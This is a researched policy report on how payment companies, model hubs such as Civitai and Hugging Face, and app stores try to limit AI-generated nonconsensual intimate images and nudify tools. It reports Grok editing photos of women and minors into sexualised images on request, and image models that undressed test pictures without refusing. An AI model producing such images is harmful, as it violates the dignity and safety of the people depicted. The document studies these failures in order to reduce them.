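When a customer enters card details on a website, a payment processor such as Stripe passes them to the acquiring bank, which handles card payments for the merchant. That bank sends a payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. If the issuing bank approves, the merchant receives the money, minus fees. One company may do more than one of these jobs.

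The issuing bank can decline a payment, but it knows little about what the merchant sells. The processor or the acquiring bank can close the merchant's account, which stops all card payments through that account. The card networks set rules for acquiring banks and can fine a bank whose merchants break them.

Payment companies have financial reasons to be cautious. If customers dispute their charges and the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank may have to refund them. The fees are small compensation for that risk. In 2023, Stripe normally charged 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. On a $15 subscription that comes to about 74 cents, and the banks and the card network take a share.

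A payment company doesn't see the pictures a customer makes, and it may not look at the merchant's website either. Stripe's rules prohibited pornography, but 404 Media found that Stripe was processing subscriptions for Mage.Space, a site that let only paying customers generate sexual images. Mage.Space's terms banned nonconsensual images, but reporters could easily find them by searching the site for a celebrity's name and a sex act.

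### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai hosts image models and also generates images for customers, who pay in a site currency called Buzz. Civitai (2025) says payment companies told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose card payments. It gave this account nine months later, when it was still looking for a way around the ultimatum.

That spring, Civitai partly conceded. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money on content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find. The processor still left. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users three days' notice that card payments would pause, but the processor ended them a day early, without warning.

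The same week, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new American law against nonconsensual intimate images (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

The ban removed at least 50,000 models, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic cited in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, although people re-uploaded some of them elsewhere. Most of the removed models depicted film stars and internet celebrities, but Maiberg had also found models of unknown private people. Civitai had always prohibited users from making nonconsensual pornography on the site, but users could download a model of a person and a model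 of a sex act, then combine the two on their own or rented computers.

That last step involved no card payment, so the payment companies could affect it only because the hub that supplied the files needed income from its other customers. A group of more than 100 people had started copying the models, but Civitai removed many sooner than the group expected. One prolific maker of nonconsensual images complained of being badly affected. Maiberg still expected the disruption to be short because the creators had kept their files.

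Many users had meanwhile moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site with a tool for importing models from Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornography and content based on real celebrities, and switched off the import tool. *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the site blamed requirements from card organisations and regulators. Users who had moved therefore faced similar restrictions within two months. A criminal seller with several AI suppliers may survive losing one because each supplier acts separately, but websites that take cards all depend on the same few networks.

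### Half the buyers, most of the activity

Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, bank transfers and gift cards. It had told users to expect card payments to resume in June 2025, but they did not resume until October, and only for a restricted version of the site.

The number of users who bought Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, according to Civitai. If all the April buyers had paid by card, and the September buyers were those who had switched to another method, displacement would be 47%. The formula for reduction in harm would give 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.47), or 0.53. But 0.53 is the reduction in the number of buyers, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong.

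The loss of card payments may not explain the whole drop. Civitai banned popular content in the same months, which gave some customers a reason to leave even if they could still pay. It had also encouraged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before the cut-off, so some loyal customers didn't need to buy again in September. Civitai's figures are for buyers, not revenue, and the company had an interest in showing how badly the payment companies had hurt it.

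Use of the site seems to have fallen much less. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an analysis by a Civitai user, found 12% fewer published generations in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of March to June. The real fall was probably larger, because that average includes days after the new rules and, in June, after the loss of card payments. Even so, a site can apparently lose half its buyers and keep most of its activity, at least for a while. Civitai said in May that it had months of money left.

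In October 2025 Civitai opened a separate site, Civitai Green, which excludes sexual content and takes cards through Stripe. On the main site, users could no longer spend free Buzz, the site's credits, on sexual images and had to use a kind of Buzz they bought or earned from other users. Civitai said the payment companies required this change before it could offer card payments. It also said the change would deter people who used free credits to probe its safety systems.

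Civitai took the division further in April 2026. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* reports that mature content moved to civitai.red, leaving civitai.com without sexual content. A competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, says the mature site takes only cryptocurrency.

Both sites were still running in November 2026. A creator can now give a model a different title, description and cover on each, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) explains that both versions are still one model, with the same files and download count. For such a model, pressure from payment companies has changed how Civitai presents the file but has not made it harder to get.

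Civitai announced plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site, so that no payment company or government could shut them all down. If it succeeds, payment companies will have pushed Civitai towards a network they can't influence.

### Three banks and a lot of pills

Research on email spam provides better evidence that cutting off payments can work. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues followed links in spam, placed more than a hundred test orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and used the payment records to identify the merchants' banks. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their sample.

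The sellers used many web hosts and domain names, and could replace a blocked domain cheaply within hours. Finding a new bank took much longer, because the bank had to examine the merchant and accept the risk, and few were willing to.

*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) then studied what happened when trademark owners and card networks acted on this weakness. Investigators bought a product, identified the acquiring bank and complained to the card network, and the bank then had to act against the merchant or risk a penalty. A sustained campaign accomplished much more than a single complaint. Some sellers found another bank, but where complaints continued, sellers had trouble keeping any account open, and some businesses closed.

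The campaign worked because customers wanted to pay by card, few banks would process the merchants' card payments, and trademark owners were willing to pay for repeated test purchases. The goods were also clearly counterfeit or unlawfully sold, so a bank didn't have to make a difficult judgement about them.

Nudify services meet some of these conditions. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson et al., 2025) examined 20 popular sites and found that they took both cards and cryptocurrency. Their customers are ordinary people, for whom a card is usually the easiest way to pay. A bank could recognise the sites as easily as a host could, and an investigator could test the payment page without uploading a picture of a real person.

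The victims of nudify sites are mostly individuals, including schoolchildren, who can't fund months of test purchases as a software company can. Cryptocurrency is also easier to use than it was in 2012. Anyone able to run an image model at home has a free substitute, though this may matter less than it seems. People who bought pirated software from spammers could often have found it free elsewhere, but they paid for convenience, as many customers of nudify sites probably do.

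Payment companies have a harder time cutting off sellers of criminal AI tools. WormGPT's seller was already accepting cryptocurrency in 2023, and a customer who buys a tool for fraud has more reason to avoid paying by card than someone who buys medicine.

### A letter from 47 attorneys general

In August 2025, 47 State Attorneys General (2025), including those of several American territories, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about nonconsensual fake intimate images. They asked the companies to describe how they find sellers of these images and of tools for making them, and how they stop those sellers from taking payments. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more.

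The letter says sellers displayed the companies' logos on their pages. A logo doesn't prove that the company knowingly accepted the seller, because the payment may go through an account opened for another business. A test purchase can show which account receives the money. The attorneys general wanted the companies to look for such sellers themselves instead of waiting for complaints. But they set no deadline, threatened no penalty and cited no law that obliged the companies to reply.

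The officials had asked for a narrow measure, but they also welcomed action that some payment companies had already taken, and one of their three examples was the decision to cut off Civitai. If Civitai's account of the ultimatum is accurate, that action went much further than the officials' request, because the processors wanted all sexual content removed, and most of it had nothing to do with the harm described in the letter.

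### Lawful sellers who lost their accounts

The spam campaign relied on complaints about particular products, but payment companies often exclude whole categories, which is cheaper than examining each merchant. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, told 404 Media in 2023 that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey had reported a ban by Stripe. Some performers therefore couldn't sell pictures of themselves through Stripe, even though it was processing payments for Mage.Space, which sold fake pictures of other people.

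Publishers of drawn fiction have had similar trouble. A few weeks before Christmas, the adult manga publisher FAKKU lost its longtime account with a payment processor without warning. FAKKU blamed new AI compliance systems and a misunderstanding of manga (Tai, 2026, *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options*). Stripe banned another publisher, Manga Planet, which closed its digital platform in March 2026, citing payment restrictions as one reason.

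The merchant's customers may have no one to appeal to. In 2026 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter suspended a comic that had raised $10,592 from 198 backers. Bleeding Cool's *Kickstarter Starts Suspending Crowdfunders Over Content, Blames Stripe* quotes Kickstarter's message to the artist, which said that Stripe had judged the project unsupportable and that Kickstarter could not reinstate it. The artist had no contract with Stripe to argue over.

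Kickstarter's new rules allow "spicy" literature but forbid "explicitly sexual" content, and Wargamer's *Major TTRPG marketplace Kickstarter bans lewd content in confusing new rules* criticizes them for not explaining the difference. A legislature would have to defend such a vague distinction in court, but a payment company can usually rely on its contract.

Defenders of these companies can reply that a business should be free to choose its customers, and that public authorities are too slow to deal with sites that can reopen within days. This is a good argument when merchants have plenty of alternatives, but a much weaker one when nearly all of them need the same two card networks.

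Governments can also use this dependence to pressure merchants without passing a law. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that served businesses it suspected of fraud, especially payday lenders. A bank regulator's list of high-risk businesses also included pornography and gun sales. Critics objected that banks dropped lawful customers to avoid trouble with the government, and the department ended the operation in 2017.

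President Trump's order on fair banking, signed on 7 August 2025, condemns that operation. It tells bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason for action, and to look for banks that refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Fifteen days later, the attorneys general asked payment companies to be more aggressive. A bank could satisfy both by cutting off only merchants that deal in nonconsensual images, but it would have to examine each merchant, which costs more than banning the whole category. The troubles of FAKKU, Manga Planet and Kickstarter's artists reached a crisis after the order was signed, so the order has evidently not stopped payment companies from refusing lawful adult work.

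### Where no money changes hands

Like hosts, payment companies have no influence over someone who runs a model at home. They also can't do much about a state hacking group, because its money comes from a government budget rather than from customers.

Even a service with customers can operate without card payments for a time if it is willing to shrink, as Civitai was. Payment companies have the most power over services that depend on impulse purchases by people with little technical skill. A pupil who wants a fake nude of a classmate may have a bank card but no cryptocurrency, and may not know how to install an image model. Some of these customers will give up if their card payment fails. Nobody has measured how many, but even if it is only a modest share, some victims would be spared.

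## Can model hubs stop a model from spreading?

Someone who runs an image model at home doesn't have to pay by card but does need the model's weights, which usually come from a model hub. A hub stores weights, keeps earlier versions when developers update them, and lets visitors search by name, task or popularity. Some hubs also run models on their own machines, so a visitor can use one by typing a request or uploading a picture on a web page. Hugging Face, the largest general hub, calls these hosted demonstrations Spaces. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) counted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces there in July 2026.

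In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) call hubs a possible "regulatory access point". A regulator can't track every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model, but it can deal with a company that many of them use. The table lists what such a company can do about a model it objects to.

| Measure | What it changes | Who can still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the hosted demonstration | Visitors can't run the model in a browser | Anyone able to run a downloaded copy |
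| Hide it from search and popularity lists | Fewer people come across it | Anyone with the link |
| Require an account or an accepted licence | The hub has a name and an email address | Nearly anyone, if the hub doesn't verify these details |
| Approve each downloader | Only people on a list can download it | Anyone who gets a copy from an approved person |
| Remove the model | Downloads from the hub end | Anyone who has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
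| Ban the uploader | That account can't upload more | Anyone with a copy, and the uploader can open a new account |

To decide which models to act on, hubs write rules, take reports from users, and scan names, descriptions and sample images.

### GPT-4chan and LLaMA

Hugging Face had no written rules for models when it faced its first well-known case. In mid-2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. His chatbot posted on the board more than 30,000 times before he switched it off. He also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

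Three days later, the hub's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the hosted demonstration. According to Gorwa and Veale, the staff eventually blocked access completely because they couldn't find a licence or a gate that would restrict the model to research. The block did not affect the 30,000 posts, which came from Kilcher's own copy, but viewers of his video could no longer get the model from Hugging Face with one click.

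Meta tried a gate the following year, giving LLaMA's weights only to researchers. Someone soon put them on BitTorrent, a network in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. That one leak defeated the gate, and by August 2023 LLaMA was among the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Meta still used a similar gate on Hugging Face for LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which people could download only if their email address was on an approved list.

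### What makes a model harder to judge than a picture?

A model is harder to moderate than a picture because it may contain forbidden material that nobody can see by looking at the file. Gorwa and Veale cite research finding that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine details from many sources into something that appeared in none of them, such as a profile of a private person, so even a moderator who had all the training data might miss the problem.

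Because a model is a tool, the moderator has to decide whether to judge it by what its maker intended, by what people are known to have done with it, or by what it could do. Intentions are the easiest to check because they often appear in the title or description, but an uploader can leave them out. To learn about misuse, a hub has to follow what happens on other people's computers. A rule based on what a model could do would cover nearly every good image model, since almost anyone can fine-tune one to make fake nudes.

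Uncensored language models are hard to judge under any of these standards. Hugging Face's rules of August 2023 prohibited malware and anything that promoted scams or weapons development, but did not specifically address models that had only had their refusals removed. A novelist and a fraudster may both want such a model, and the hub cannot tell from the download which of them is asking for it.

Broad rules also make a hub easier to use for censorship. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people make recordings of Xi Jinping singing, citing the underlying software's licence, which banned political uses. Hugging Face at first withheld part of the takedown request, and later said the request came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials were behind it. In 2021 the software-sharing site GitHub had received requests from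 China to remove similar programs, but many of the programs apparently stayed available in Europe. Gorwa and Veale think that if hubs enforce licences at all, they should enforce only those on an approved list.

A large model hub could have a person look briefly at every new model. Hugging Face grew from about 300,000 models in August 2023 to 2.9 million in July 2026, or by roughly 2,400 a day. If a person spent ten minutes on each new one, the hub would need about fifty reviewers on duty every day, which a company of its size could afford. But ten minutes is only enough time to read a model's page, not to find out what the model can do. Gorwa and Veale propose that hubs publish a standard complaint form specifying the tests or records of misuse that a complainant must supply. The hub would then check that evidence instead of investigating every model from scratch.

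### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

The best measurements of what hubs distribute concern models that imitate a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", and found that these almost always produced realistic pictures of an identifiable person. There were 34,439 of these models by the end of 2024, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of 433 downloads each. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

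Hawkins and colleagues then manually sorted 15,349 models from the two most popular image families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 imitated real people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. The two hubs aren't strictly comparable, partly because the study had to use a different popularity cut-off for each.

Of the 34,439 models, 80% were LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptation), which are small add-ons to a general image model. A model's weights are arranged in large grids. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a grid W, whereas LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A:

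new weights = W + B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains 9 million numbers. With a width of 16, a common choice, B and A together contain 96,000 (2 × 3,000 × 16), or about 1% as many, so training them takes little compute. Hawkins and colleagues found claims in guides that a LoRA of any person could be made from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

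A hub that deletes a LoRA leaves up the general model it modifies, and the hub can't delete that model without taking it away from its lawful users. Someone with a good graphics card can replace the deleted LoRA in an evening. Deletion mostly protects against people who can't train a model or won't make the effort.

Searching for incriminating tags finds few models. Of the 34,439 models, 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 had "nsfw", although 4,998 had "sexy". Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the models had been used to make pornography.

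Targeting uploaders is more promising. The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half had uploaded a single model, while the rest averaged 23 and one had uploaded 975. Banning a few hundred prolific accounts could slow the supply considerably, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

Civitai did better with material it treated as a higher priority. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of children. They take this as a sign that active enforcement can work, but add that people usually share such material in more restricted places, where the study did not look.

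### Where the banned models went

After Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people in May 2025, 404 Media obtained a list of them from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic and looked for them on Hugging Face that July. It found more than 5,000. The uploaders had given them bland names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her. A separate website, built by the group that had organised the copying, listed which person each file depicted.

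About a tenth of the deleted models were therefore available again, on one other hub, within about two months. They may have accounted for more than a tenth of the demand, because a few models get a disproportionate share of downloads. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular models made up 0.3% of the total but 9.6% of the downloads. If the group copied the popular models first, 5,000 copies could have satisfied far more than a tenth of the users. But the copies had lost their descriptive titles and their place in a busy hub's search results, and users had to know about the separate website to find them.

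Download counts from after the ban would settle the question, but 404 Media counted copies, and Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads from before the ban. Hugging Face publishes monthly download figures, so a researcher with Wagner and Cetinic's list could compare each copy with the original. The comparison would be rough because Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether these figures were cumulative totals or monthly counts of requests from software.

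Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up. Transformer had also found a model, almost five months old, for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face's spokeswoman asked people to report such content. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of web addresses, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded many of them.

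Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of a person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents. Either Hugging Face had narrowed its policy, or 404 Media and Hawkins and colleagues read it differently. Both versions of the rules clearly covered the openly pornographic models that Transformer reported, so vague wording can't explain why some of them stayed on the hub.

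Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without waiting for journalists. Civitai identifies each file by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and the copiers' website let visitors search by that fingerprint. With little effort, Hugging Face could have compared these fingerprints with those of its own files to find copies that people had uploaded unchanged.

Users had been preparing for such removals for years. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user wrote that he had spent an hour downloading all the celebrity models he had liked. In April 2024, Civitai introduced Vault, private storage where users can keep a model even after the site deletes it. The hub also gave uploaders short notice of the 2025 ban, which was fair to people who had uploaded innocent models but also gave time to people who wanted to copy the banned ones.

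### Fake nudes in a browser

People can use a Space without downloading anything. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. They gave each of nine models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a single request for a topless version. Seven models produced one. The researchers didn't try to disguise the request or get round any refusal.

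They also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces, up to 100 for each of 14 kinds of task. Only 3% of those that produced images or video showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. The language model may have made mistakes, and it could detect only the protections that the Spaces' creators had written. But the finding fits with the test of nine models.

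To see what people ask for, the researchers opened their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests and classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, so most of the potential victims were not celebrities, although the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

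The 73% may not be a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. A new tool with no reputation may attract an unusual number of people who have already failed to get what they want elsewhere, and someone who receives an error message may rephrase the request and be counted twice. The figure is good evidence that such demand exists on Hugging Face, but it doesn't measure the share for all image-editing Spaces.

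Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face questioning what the company was doing to protect women and children. The letter was dated 30 July, two days after the findings came out. In August an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make fake nudes. Such a test avoids the problem of hidden intentions because it checks what the tool does. Many ordinary image editors would fail it, but instead of removing them, the hub could require their creators to add an output filter before the Spaces went back online.

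### Who follows the copies?

Copies survive a removal, but a hub can still take away what made the model easy to find and use. Whether the surviving copies or the lost convenience matters more depends on the user. The people who organised the Civitai archive had the files, the skill and a place to exchange links, and losing one hub delayed them somewhat. Someone who looks for a free tool in a browser may have none of these. If the tool blocks the request, that person has to find another, pay a nudify site or learn to run a model, all of which take more effort than using a Space.

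Hosted demonstrations are the best place for a hub to act. Hugging Face runs these demonstrations, called Spaces, on its own machines, so it can switch one off for every user at once. It can't disable copies of a model file that people have already downloaded. A filter on Spaces would also leave the weights available for researchers and artists to download.

Removing the files helps less, though it is more effective if the hub keeps removing new copies. GitHub deleted copies of the nudify program DeepNude in 2019, yet Gorwa and Veale found several copycat versions there in the autumn of 2023. People who dislike moderation can also move to another hub. Shoggoth, launched in 2023, exchanged files directly between users' computers so that no company could remove them, but it had no hosted demonstrations for people who wanted to use a model in a browser.

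To stop one skilled person from getting a language model's help with something catastrophic, a hub would have to act before the model's first public download. It could hold back the most capable new models for a safety test, but it would need the developer's cooperation, because the developer could publish the weights elsewhere.

### One company between the weights and the user

Hugging Face has employed the core maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, since February 2026, so its power now extends beyond distribution to local execution. Lee and colleagues describe how llama.cpp can download models directly from the hub, and how a conversion tool turns the hub's files into the format it reads. Independent contributors made about 65% of the accepted changes to llama.cpp in its first months, but only about 30% by 2026. A user who accepts the default settings may therefore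 depend on one company for the model file, the conversion and the program.

In 2023 Hugging Face had competing investors, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company. Nvidia has far more money to spend on moderation than Hugging Face, and a government that already regulates its chip exports could put pressure on it. But Nvidia also competes with AMD, Intel, Apple and Huawei, whose chips llama.cpp supports. It could give their hardware less attention in llama.cpp without removing any models. Since llama.cpp is open source, unhappy developers could continue from the existing code, though they would have to find people to maintain it.

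A stricter Hugging Face could also lose developers to other hubs. Alibaba runs one in China called ModelScope, where American regulators and congressional committees have much less influence. If a developer publishes a model on both hubs, it stays available as long as one of them keeps the file. Chinese hubs have to satisfy their own government, though, and would probably be even quicker than Hugging Face to remove a model that depicts Xi Jinping singing.

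## What can app stores block?

Few people will download a model's weights from a hub, but many will install an app that uses a model. Outside China, most phone apps come from Apple's App Store or Google Play. *Ad Personalization and Transparency in Mobile Ecosystems* (Breuer, Becker and Hollick, 2026) calls the two stores a duopoly. Apple and Google decide which apps to admit, how to rank them in search and when to remove them. They also process in-app purchases and keep up to 30% of the money.

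### Review, ratings and removal

A developer submits a finished app with a description and, if needed, a login for the reviewer. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and the developer must keep its servers running so that reviewers can try all the functions. Reviewers can test a calculator more thoroughly than an image editor that accepts any request. If the model runs on the developer's server, the developer can also change the model's behavior after approval without submitting a new version of the app.

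Apple and Google both ban nudify apps. Google explicitly bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, while Apple has long relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Age ratings depend on developers' own answers to a questionnaire. Parental controls use these ratings, so a false answer can get an adult app past the controls.

Removal stops new installations, but it doesn't necessarily affect copies already on phones. The company can also close the developer's account, which takes down any other apps the developer has there.

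Installing apps from outside the official store is much easier on Android than on iPhones. iPhone users can normally install apps only from Apple's store. In the European Union, developers can also offer apps through other stores or their own websites, and in Japan they can use other stores. Apple still checks these apps, but against only some of its rules. In April 2026, those rules included the bans on hidden features and dishonest age ratings, but not the ban on pornography.

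Android users can install an app from a website or a rival store after a warning. Google announced in August 2025 that Android phones with its services would only install apps from developers who had verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. It later promised experienced users a way to install apps from unverified developers. Google learns who made an app from this verification, but not what the app does.

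### Counting nudify apps

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group run by an American non-profit, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the apps that came up and dozens more from a list CNBC supplied. The testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women, then asked the apps to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features. If an app had none, they judged it by the templates it displayed.

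The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* lists 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, though the project later wrote of more than 100. The count includes apps that would only put a woman in a bikini.

A second study, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, examined app store search in April. Using new accounts, the testers entered seven terms, including "deepnude" and "face swap", and tried the top ten results for each. About 40% of the apps could depict women nude or scantily clad. In three of the Apple searches, the first result was an advertisement for a nudify app. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more such apps and Google's to two.

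A third study, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), used accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy.

| Study | Apps tested | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Search results and CNBC's list | 47 on Apple's store, 55 on Google's | 705 million | $117 million |
| April 2026 | Top 10 results for 7 terms | 18 of 46 on Apple's store, 20 of 49 on Google's | 483 million | $122 million |
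| October 2026 | Top 15 results for 14 terms | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The downloads and revenue are estimates by the analytics firm AppMagic. Some apps appear in more than one set, so adding the totals would count them twice. The totals also cover all uses of these apps. DreamFace, for example, which had more than 10 million downloads by January, also makes talking avatars and lip-synced videos. The October set averages 41 million downloads per app, so it must include some very popular general editors. No one outside the companies knows how many users digitally undressed someone with these apps.

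### What happened after the complaints

Apple said it removed 28 apps after the January study, although the project counted 27, and Google removed 31. Each company removed more than half of the apps listed for its store. Arora (2026) reported in *AI “Nudify” apps are still slipping through Google and Apple’s app stores* that Apple later restored two apps after their developers fixed them. After the April study, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

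Some apps stayed available and became safer. When the project retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart for the April study, the apps no longer made nude pictures but would still put women in bikinis. A developer with many ordinary customers has good reason to add a filter if it would otherwise lose its place in the store.

By October both companies had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least on the teenager's accounts. The testers still found nudify apps by searching for broader terms. One account on each store had parental controls that required a parent to approve every download, but a parent might see nothing wrong with an app rated suitable for a 13-year-old. Apps that Apple and Google removed during the study kept working on the test phones.

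The companies have often acted only after outsiders complained. In 2024 Apple removed four apps when reporters asked about them, according to Context's *Deepfake porn tools bypass safeguards to hide in Apple app store*. It removed another group the next year after questions from the BBC. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five within 28 days. Apple at first removed three, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). Apple later said it had complied.

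This record probably makes the stores look slower to remove apps than they are, because removals that nobody requested rarely make the news. Google says it has deleted hundreds of nudify apps. But the project found its examples with obvious search words and simple tests that either company could have run.

### A pet-photo editor with a second menu

Apple tightened its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the project asked it to comment on the third study. TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell’App Store* (2026) explains that the rules now explicitly mention nonconsensual intimate images, and that developers who try to hide a feature in an app's code can lose their accounts. Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules* describes the change as an extension of existing bans and expresses doubt that clearer wording will stop developers who disguise their apps.

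A case published two weeks later supports that doubt. AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as language tutors, workout coaches and similar tools. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* describes an app that dressed pets in human clothes. Some users saw a menu for making sexual deepfakes instead, apparently including those who had tapped a Facebook or Instagram advertisement for the hidden feature. A reviewer who opened the app normally would probably have seen only the pet feature.

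Apple removed 19 of the apps after WIRED contacted it. Google had already removed most of those in its store. In September, AI Forensics had found 27 apps live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. These apps existed to make deepfakes, so their downloads are a better measure of demand for deepfakes than the hundreds of millions of downloads of general editors, though far from a complete one.

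Apple and Google processed the payments, so they have evidence that a reviewer lacks. A pet-photo editor warrants another review if most of its customers arrive from sexual advertisements and buy large packs of credits. After approving an app, the companies could also retest it from accounts that resemble those of ordinary customers.

General face-swap apps are harder to judge because the same function can make a joke or a fake nude. A subheading in 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* suggests that Apple might ban them entirely. A ban would be simple to enforce, but many harmless users would lose access to the apps. Requiring the apps to reject nude source pictures would restrict them much less.

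### Grok

In January 2026 users of the social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed minors. The company Copyleaks estimated that there was about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute at the peak, according to Business Today's *Apple, Google pull ‘nudify’ apps*. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove both X and the separate Grok app.

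Neither company did. X first limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Apple later told senators it had privately threatened to remove Grok, according to UA.News' *Apple Requires Developers to Remove Non-Consensual Sexual Images*, which cites The Verge. In the project's April tests, the Grok app refused to undress women.

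Apple's threat may have contributed to this change, but regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating at the same time, and Britain had threatened a ban. There is no good way to separate their influence from Apple's.

A private warning made some sense, because removing X would have denied new users an entire social network over one feature. But Apple had simply removed many smaller apps, and the public couldn't see what it had demanded of X or by what date. The underlying model, Grok, also remained available to other developers. One of the apps in the April study, Uncensored AI, used it to make a topless picture. The app's developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings.

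### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as a free app and as open weights. Regulators objected to how the app handled personal data. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek for information, and the app disappeared from both app stores in Italy the next day. The authority then ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in China without their consent. DeepSeek stopped these transfers and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

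Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google that June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act because it sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. The companies had to examine her complaint, but they could decide whether to block the app.

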